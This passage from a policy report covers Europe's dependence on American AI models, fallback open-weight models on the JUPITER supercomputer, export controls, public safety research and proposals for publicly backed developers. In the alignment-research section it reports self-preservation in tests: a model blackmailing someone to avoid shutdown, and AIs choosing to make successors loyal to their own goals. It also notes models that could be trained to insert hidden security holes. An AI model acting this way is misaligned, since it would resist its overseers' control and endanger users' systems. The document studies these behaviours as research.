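Using Chinese models creates a different kind of dependence. The Chinese government can't switch off a model that Europeans have already downloaded, but it could stop companies from releasing the next one, or the companies might decide to keep their best models private. Matthias Hein, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, warned in June that nobody should count on commercial developers to keep publishing weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

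American restrictions could also slow the Chinese developers. The French AI and Digital Council believes that companies such as DeepSeek almost certainly caught up partly through distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. If the United States blocked foreign access to its best models for a year, distillation would become harder and the open-weight models might fall further behind. Europe would then have weaker models to fall back on while it was cut off from the American ones.

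The US government might try to restrict open-weight models too. It debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Even if it later imposed one, people abroad could keep using the copies they already had.

### How many people JUPITER could serve

JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100 chips. Amazon's Ergo is a convenient model for an estimate because Raschka's site lists its size as 1.1 trillion parameters, with 55 billion active per token. At two operations per active parameter, Ergo needs about 1.1 × 10^11 operations per token.

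Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose they achieve 10% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second, compared with the 40% typical of training. The whole machine could then process

24,000 × 10^14 ÷ (1.1 × 10^11) ≈ 22 million tokens a second

or about 1.9 trillion a day. Most people work at similar hours, so some of that capacity would sit idle at night. If a third of it is usable, JUPITER could process about 630 billion tokens a day for them. The daily use per person in the table is an assumption.

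| Type of use | Tokens per person per day | People served by all of JUPITER | People served by a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and drafting | 20,000 | 31 million | 3.1 million |
| Long documents and research | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Agents that write or check software | 20 million | 31,000 | 3,100 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. Even so, one public machine could give basic help to a very large workforce. France has roughly 6 million public employees, and about a fifth of JUPITER could answer their everyday questions. The whole machine could support only a small fraction of them if each used agents all day.

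Cyberdefence has fewer users, but each needs many more tokens. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated company network. A tenth of JUPITER, running continuously, could complete about 1,900 such attempts a day. That is enough to check many hospitals and power stations, so the weaker model would probably be a bigger problem than the number of chips.

The service needs at least enough chips to hold the model in memory. At one byte per parameter, Ergo's weights fill the memory of 14 H100s, and each copy needs perhaps 24 to leave room for users' requests. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), would fill 35 H100s.

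#### Having it ready in time

JUPITER's operators would have to adapt it for this work. A supercomputer normally queues jobs and runs each one until it finishes, but a public service has to answer within seconds at any hour. Engineers would have to install the model, connect it securely to ministries' networks and test it on the ministries' work. Climate scientists and start-ups would lose computing time.

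Suppose a substitute can do a share g of the lost model's work and takes d days to start, while the cut-off lasts T days. If the losses build up evenly, the fallback recovers

F ÷ L = g × (1 − d ÷ T)

of the total, or nothing if the cut-off ends before the substitute starts. With g at 80%, a substitute that took 30 days to start would have been useless in June. It would recover 53% of the loss in a 90-day cut-off and 73% in a year-long one. A substitute that started in two days would have recovered 71% of the loss even in June.

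In the earlier invented example, enforcing the rule became worthwhile for the government once the fallback made up for a quarter of the possible loss. At 80% quality, the service would have to start within about 12 days of the beginning of an 18-day cut-off. A government that owns thousands of chips but has made no preparations could easily miss that deadline. A quick start would help less for advanced cyberdefence, where the fallback's quality (g) may be much lower.

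### American chips and licences

The fallback still depends on the United States for hardware. JUPITER's AI chips come from Nvidia, and the European Commission has letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Those letters do not bind the American government, which decides whether the companies may export the chips.

European countries have already come close to having chips withheld. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into tiers for access to advanced chips. Shamir notes that western European countries were in the top tier, but much of eastern Europe was in the second. Under the rule, some EU countries faced tighter limits than others on American chips for new machines. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

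A chip embargo would take effect much more slowly than an order to switch off a model. If 5% of a machine's working chips failed each year and its operators could not replace them, 77% would still work after five years. Losing access to newer chips would do more harm, since the best open-weight models are getting bigger and need more memory.

#### Control over other people's data centres

Control over supply can extend to chips that a foreign company already owns. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian company could own both the building and the chips and still need American permission to serve a Chinese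 developer.

The rule also places restrictions on selling advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Its terms on serving Chinese customers do not appear to be limited to Asia, so a European gigafactory that rented many chips to Moonshot would probably need a licence too.

The United States can therefore limit what computing power Chinese developers rent in many countries without owning the machines, whereas EuroHPC can deny developers access only to its own machines.

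### Safety or rivalry

The November rule is mainly about rivalry with China. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits on American technology. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where its customer is based, not on how well that customer tests its models. The conditions on the Gulf chip deals were also mostly about security and who could use the chips.

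Slowing Chinese developers could improve safety somewhat by giving defenders more time to repair their systems before those developers release powerful open-weight models. But Moonshot and Z.ai would have no reason to improve their safeguards, because better safeguards would not bring them more chips. The rule could also delay the models that Europe would use as its fallback.

The June order is harder to classify. It began with a report about weak safeguards and ended with a stronger safeguard, which suggests a real concern for safety. But it restricted access by nationality instead of by risk, so it would have allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 while excluding a British hospital. Americans lost access only because Anthropic failed to separate them from foreign users.

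Shamir thinks the administration may have wanted to stop everyone from using the model and chose export controls as a convenient tool. Just Security mentions that some people wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a "supply chain risk" in February. Outsiders can't settle the question because the government never published the order or explained it fully. Control over supply clearly can change a developer's safety practices, but so far the United States has used it more consistently against rivals.

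### ASML and what Europe could withhold

The United States also depends on Europe. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia. Shamir argues that Washington can't keep restricting its allies' access to models for long while American developers rely on allied components, customers and staff.

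ASML gives Europe real bargaining power, but using it would be slow and would also harm Europe. Chipmakers already have many of ASML's machines, which would keep running for a while without new deliveries. Withholding engineers and spare parts would do damage sooner, but production would fall first in Taiwan and South Korea, which have no part in the dispute, and Europe would run short of chips as well.

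The Commission also could not legally order an embargo by itself, because the Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California, so the US government also has influence over where they go. The Netherlands has blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China since 2019, largely because of American pressure. No European government is known to have threatened to withhold them from American allies or companies, and ASML's existence did not deter the June order.

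A fallback could make a threat to embargo chipmaking equipment more believable. An American order can cut off access to a model within hours, whereas the embargo might take months to hurt. A government whose hospitals and ministries could manage with a substitute model could wait for its embargo to take effect. Without a substitute, it might have to settle first.

### The case for managed dependence

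Some experts think Europe should secure access to foreign models instead of trying to do without them. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told journalists in June that Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He proposed contracts for access, linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Ito (2026) argues in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* that a country gains more from being able to choose and combine many models than from owning one.

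Shamir proposes data centres as another source of bargaining power for Europe. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until 2029 to rent chips in Colossus, a data centre built by its competitor xAI. If a developer is that short of chips, Europe could offer it capacity, and the American government might then hesitate to cut off a region hosting so much of the industry.

However, servers in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order applied to an American company and to every foreign user, wherever the chips were. The French AI and Digital Council accepts that hosting data centres could help in negotiations but says it would not prevent a cut-off. A contract wouldn't prevent one either, because a European ministry can sue Anthropic for breaking its promise but can't make it disobey an American order.

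Buying from several developers protects a country better when an order affects only one of them, as the Fable 5 order did on 12 June. It gives less protection if all the developers are American. Within two weeks of that order, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

An open-weight model could be one of the several models that Ito recommends. At EuroHPC's tender price of €2.50 per chip-hour, one copy of Ergo on 24 chips would cost

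24 × €2.50 × 8,760 hours ≈ €530,000 a year

to keep running. A fifth of JUPITER, enough for France's public employees, would cost about €105 million a year if the government reserved it permanently. It could instead keep a few copies running for testing and buy the right to take over more chips in an emergency. The current gigafactory terms offer public bodies a large block of chips only by mutual agreement, so EuroHPC would have to negotiate a stronger right.

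This would be modest insurance, and far cheaper than building a European rival to Anthropic. Ministries could keep using better American models in normal times, and staff would already know how to run the substitute.

### Weaker safeguards

A substitute may be less safe than the model it replaces. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous cyber and biology tasks that the non-profit organisation SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task but usually complied after the testers asked a few more times.

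The operators of a public service could add their own protections by checking requests and answers with a classifier, keeping records and banning users who tried to misuse it. These measures would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model and running it elsewhere, but the criminal could do that whether or not a European ministry used the model.

Hidden flaws are harder to guard against. A developer could have deliberately trained a model to insert security holes into software in rare circumstances. The Joint Research Centre's tests of Chinese models could reveal some problems but might miss this behaviour. Officials would be wise to keep a model that might have such flaws away from power-grid controls, even if they trusted it to summarise letters.

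Weak safeguards on the fallback model also reduce the benefit of enforcement. Suppose the AI Office orders an American model off the market because it helps attackers, and its users move to an open-weight model that helps them as much. The order would prevent little harm, so B would be small even if F were large. The fallback would need to be safer than the model the AI Office removed, which means building and testing its filters before anyone has to rely on them.

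## Publicly funded safety research and publicly backed frontier developers

Governments already fund safety research, which produces the filters that a fallback model would need. Developers can adopt a good method voluntarily, so influencing them this way needs no bargaining. In the compliance model, a method that makes safety cheaper lowers c, the cost of complying, for every developer at once. More ambitiously, a government or an alliance could back its own frontier developer and influence the industry from inside.

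### What safety researchers need

Much of this research concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Researchers studying how a finished model behaves mainly need access to it, which developers sell and sometimes donate. To study how training shapes behaviour, researchers have to train several models that differ in one respect. This takes many more chips but no help from a frontier developer.

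Alignment experiments can use small models. One recent experiment used about 20,000 H100-hours per model, which would cost €50,000 at the price in EuroHPC's gigafactory tender and occupy all of Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI machine, for less than four hours. A computer far too small to interest OpenAI can therefore support a lot of alignment research. But researchers need a developer's cooperation to test whether the results hold for frontier models.

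They also need salaries. AISI has £66 million a year to spend on testing and research.

### Public funding schemes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays outside researchers through a fund launched in 2025. The fund has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a year or two. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government.

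Some of the money comes from the companies whose models the research is meant to improve. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Their support makes the fund bigger, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant might hesitate to embarrass a sponsor.

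A second grant is also uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government said another round would open that summer, but by August AISI was saying it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Computing time comes separately. Although safety research is one of Isambard-AI's official purposes, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a general call for projects on the machine, lists materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research among its priorities but not safety. A safety team could still apply, and the largest grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would be enough for 70 models like those in the experiment above.

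Some safety teams have obtained computing time through AISI. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) says that the work was possible only because AISI granted access to Isambard-AI. The work also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a charity funded the research group. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives similar credit to the centre that runs Isambard-AI. Recipients may overstate their dependence out of gratitude, since they could have rented the chips elsewhere, but a bill of a few hundred thousand euros could stop a small non-profit group from doing so.

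Other countries have smaller schemes. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and philanthropic donors offered $20 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning.

### From a public machine to a developer's practice

The experiment with the 20,000-hour models is worth tracing because two frontier developers have since published work on the same idea. Language models learn from web text that contains many stories about AI systems deceiving or attacking people, and they might pick up from these stories how an AI is expected to behave.

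Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, tested this with a co-author from AISI, partly on Isambard-AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

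The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the invented documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
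| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team wrote no training documents for the scenarios in the last column, so the model can't simply have memorised those answers. Much of the benefit remained after the model was later trained as a chatbot. The method lowered scores on general ability tests by 2–4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training also worked well, so a developer could try the method on an existing model. But the models were too small to carry out real tasks, and choosing the right answer in a quiz is much easier than behaving well while running software.

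OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of the method on a larger model, using the Cambridge team's documents. The documents improved answers to the original questions, but in realistic conversations and tasks using software tools, stories about good AI worked no better overall than stories about bad AI. OpenAI used one set of documents and left out its normal safety training to isolate their effect, so a different version might still work.

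Anthropic had more success with a related method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the company's written principles and on stories about admirable AI. In a fictional test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has applied the study's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

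Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, two months before the Cambridge paper, so that paper can't explain why Anthropic started alignment pretraining. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post, traces the idea to research that Tomasz Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. Korbak later worked at AISI and then moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote the March test. Public institutions may pass on a good deal of knowledge through people who change jobs, and this influence is harder to trace than citations.

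Research on public compute is not known to have led any frontier developer to put a safety method into a product. The Cambridge work did lead OpenAI to run a test on its own compute and publish the disappointing result, which other developers can learn from. Public money is now paying for further checks, including *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which an Alignment Project grant helped to fund. Public researchers may be more useful checking methods that companies already use than inventing new ones, because companies have little reason to publicise weaknesses in their own training.

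### Designs for a publicly backed developer

A government with its own frontier developer could require its safety methods in that developer's work without waiting for a company to adopt them. It could also show rivals that the methods work, and take part in industry discussions as a developer as well as a regulator. The main proposals for such developers differ enormously in size.

| Proposal | Cost | Compute | Who decides | Safety rules |
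|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | €100 billion over five to seven years, in a version reported in 2024 | Shared European machines | Member states, if it copies CERN | No agreed set |
| Multinational partnership | Tens of billions of dollars | Members' supercomputers and gigafactories, then new sites | Member states oversee appointed managers | A general commitment to responsible development |
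| US-led allied partnership | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | A very large cluster in the United States | The US government, after consulting allies | Risk assessment before training, tests throughout, protection against foreign spies |
| Germany's SPRIND challenge | Up to €124.5 million in prizes | No compute grant named | A federal agency, with an expert jury | None named |

#### A CERN for AI

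CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share machines none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a report that the European Commission was considering CERN-inspired proposals for €100 billion of AI research. Spread over five years, that is €20 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's annual spending on compute and infrastructure at its latest quarterly rate.

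In February 2025 the Commission called its planned gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", although they will rent out computing time and have no common research programme. That November it also began a €107 million pilot called RAISE, which pools resources for scientists who study or use AI.

An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would also need limits on publication that CERN doesn't have. CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results. A frontier developer that followed the same rule would give its methods to everyone, including people who want to build a dangerous model.

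#### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries such as France, Canada or South Korea that have skilled researchers and some computing power but can't keep up with the frontier alone. They would share a few core sites, divide the costs and licensing rights, and leave daily decisions to appointed managers so that the project could move quickly.

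The plan projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, assuming these costs keep growing 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold a year, respectively. A project that aims only to stay close to the frontier may not need to spend that much on training. Renting enough chips for 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would cost about €170 million at EuroHPC's tender price, though experiments, staff and failed runs would add far more.

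The planned compute is also behind schedule. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The first might now open in late 2028, mostly for private customers. The partnership would therefore have to build its own machines or rent from companies, and the plan warns that renting would create new dependence.

On staffing, the plan points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them grew up in Europe or Canada but now work for American companies, and they may be expensive to bring home.

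Safety is the least developed part of the plan. It treats responsible development as a goal and a way to attract researchers, but doesn't specify which tests a model must pass or who could stop a training run. According to the plan, joint capability would make members "rule-makers" in global AI governance. The EU has already made rules for frontier developers without having one of its own, so the partnership would be more useful for bargaining over access, or for showing that a demanding safety practice is affordable, than for making rules.

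#### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a single public-private project for the United States and its allies, with American companies as partners. It would begin with a pilot that trains a frontier model, and governments would pay for each larger stage only if the previous one had gone well. Each training run would require a risk assessment beforehand and outside tests before, during and after it. The project's security would have to withstand spies from hostile states.

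Allies would have little formal control. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Washington would probably make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could complain or leave. Belfield cites the uncomfortable precedent of the Manhattan Project. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb. The order of June 2026, which cut even close allies off from Anthropic's best models, gives governments another reason to insist on a written right of access before paying.

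The proposal assumes training compute will keep growing, perhaps to 10^29 operations by 2030, until almost nobody can afford it alone. Belfield accepts the case would be weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute. Anthropic's disclosure suggests this has partly happened, which would make a single shared cluster less necessary.

#### SPRIND's challenge

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is already funding teams with the aim of creating three European frontier AI laboratories. Its *Next Frontier AI* sets out a three-stage competition over 24 months. Up to ten teams can get €3 million each, up to six of them a further €8 million each, and up to three a final €15.5 million each. The agency wants new designs rather than refinements of existing ones.

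A team that won every stage would have €26.5 million. If it spent everything on renting chips at €2.50 per chip-hour, it could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The prize can therefore fund a proof of concept, but a frontier model would need private investment. SPRIND's best chance to ask for safety work would be before those investors arrive, but its published description of the challenge contains no requirement for it.

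#### Adapting someone else's model

A jurisdiction could also start from an existing model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Thomson Reuters used at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips and about three dozen technical staff. The final run cost under $450,000 and the whole effort about $40 million.

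On the company's own tests, which lean towards legal work, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, compared with 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. The new model was much weaker at coding, scoring 39.9 against 57.4 for Opus.

The retraining also changed the model's values. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, but its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3. A public body could use the same approach to get the behavior it wanted from a fallback model, if it checked for such losses. It would still depend on someone else to release the next model, and it would have little standing to tell frontier developers how to train theirs.

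### Mistral as a test of the idea

Mistral is the closest Europe has to a frontier developer of its own. It is a private company, but France's public investment bank is a shareholder and French ministries are customers. Its largest funding round, in September 2025, raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. Anthropic spent several times that on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have an eighth of JUPITER's computing power. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about three months to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than two and a half years to reach 10^26. The company has announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 newer chips, equivalent to roughly 40,000 H100s. OpenAI used more than 40 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

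The model's results were respectable for that budget. Mistral said Large 3 entered LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, in sixth place among open-weight models. By June 2026 Mistral was well behind Anthropic, and in December a Chinese model led the open-weight field. French officials can use Mistral's models without US permission, which is valuable, but no other developer has to match Mistral's safety practices to stay competitive.

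Mistral has not set a higher standard either. In May 2024 it signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a framework for severe risks by February 2025. Twelve companies had published one around that deadline, but Mistral had not. European ownership alone did not lead Mistral to put safety first, though its models may have posed too little risk to make a framework urgent, and a better-funded public project might behave differently.

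### Expertise and reluctance to regulate

AISI's hiring from Google DeepMind suggests that having a developer nearby can make a government more competent. Officials who talk regularly to engineers are also more likely to know which tests are practical.

Having a domestic developer to protect can make a government less willing to support binding rules, as happened during the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, and he campaigned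 against strict rules.

The three governments lost the main argument, since the final law imposed binding duties. Supporters had presented Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to American companies, but weeks after governments approved the text in February 2024, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. The deal angered several members of the European Parliament. Germany had tried to soften the law for the sake of Aleph Alpha, which moved away from building large general-purpose models later in 2024.

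Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice in July 2025, the same month it joined the call for a two-year pause. France and Germany were pushing for a higher compute threshold that year. France generally favours home industries and American companies were lobbying too, so these events don't show that Mistral alone determined French policy. But they suggest that a government that owned a frontier developer, and had promised voters that the company would succeed, would find strict rules even harder to support. Giving enforcement to a separate body, such as the AI Office, would reduce the conflict of interest.

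### Whether another developer would make the race worse

Critics of these plans worry that another frontier developer would intensify competition. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on extra tests and still release first. If a new rival appears only two months behind, the company could lose its lead by running the same tests. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

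Belfield replies that the allied project would reduce the number of competitors. As it grew, governments would direct the newest chips to it first, and companies would join because they couldn't train frontier models elsewhere. A project with a clear lead could take its time with testing. Allies would also have to discuss risky decisions before anyone made them, and the project could share some test results with rivals such as China to reassure them. This answer depends on the United States agreeing to restrict its own companies, which now seem less likely to join a government project than they did in 2024.

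The same argument doesn't support the Oxford blueprint, because the blueprint would leave the American and Chinese developers in place. It might replace competing national projects with one, which would be some improvement on France, Canada and South Korea each backing their own. SPRIND's plan would instead increase the number of projects by creating three new laboratories.

Abecassis and colleagues instead predict a "race-to-the-top", in which companies improve their conduct to avoid losing researchers to a more responsible employer. A little evidence suggests that researchers do move for such reasons. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left in 2024, publicly criticized its priorities, and joined Anthropic.

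Anthropic is also the closest precedent for entering the race to improve it. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and in September 2023 it published one of the first frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause, because the British government had asked companies for safety policies before its summit that November. Later revisions weakened many of the commitments, including Anthropic's, and its models have put more pressure on competitors to release quickly.

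A public developer would face the same trade-off. While it remained a year behind, it would add little to the race and have little influence over the leaders. If it caught up, the leaders would have to pay attention to its safety practices, but its release dates would also add to the pressure to race. Its founding members could limit that pressure by agreeing in advance on tests that every model must pass and giving an independent body the power to delay a release. Of the four designs, only Belfield's makes testing a firm part of the plan, and it leaves the final decision with the United States.
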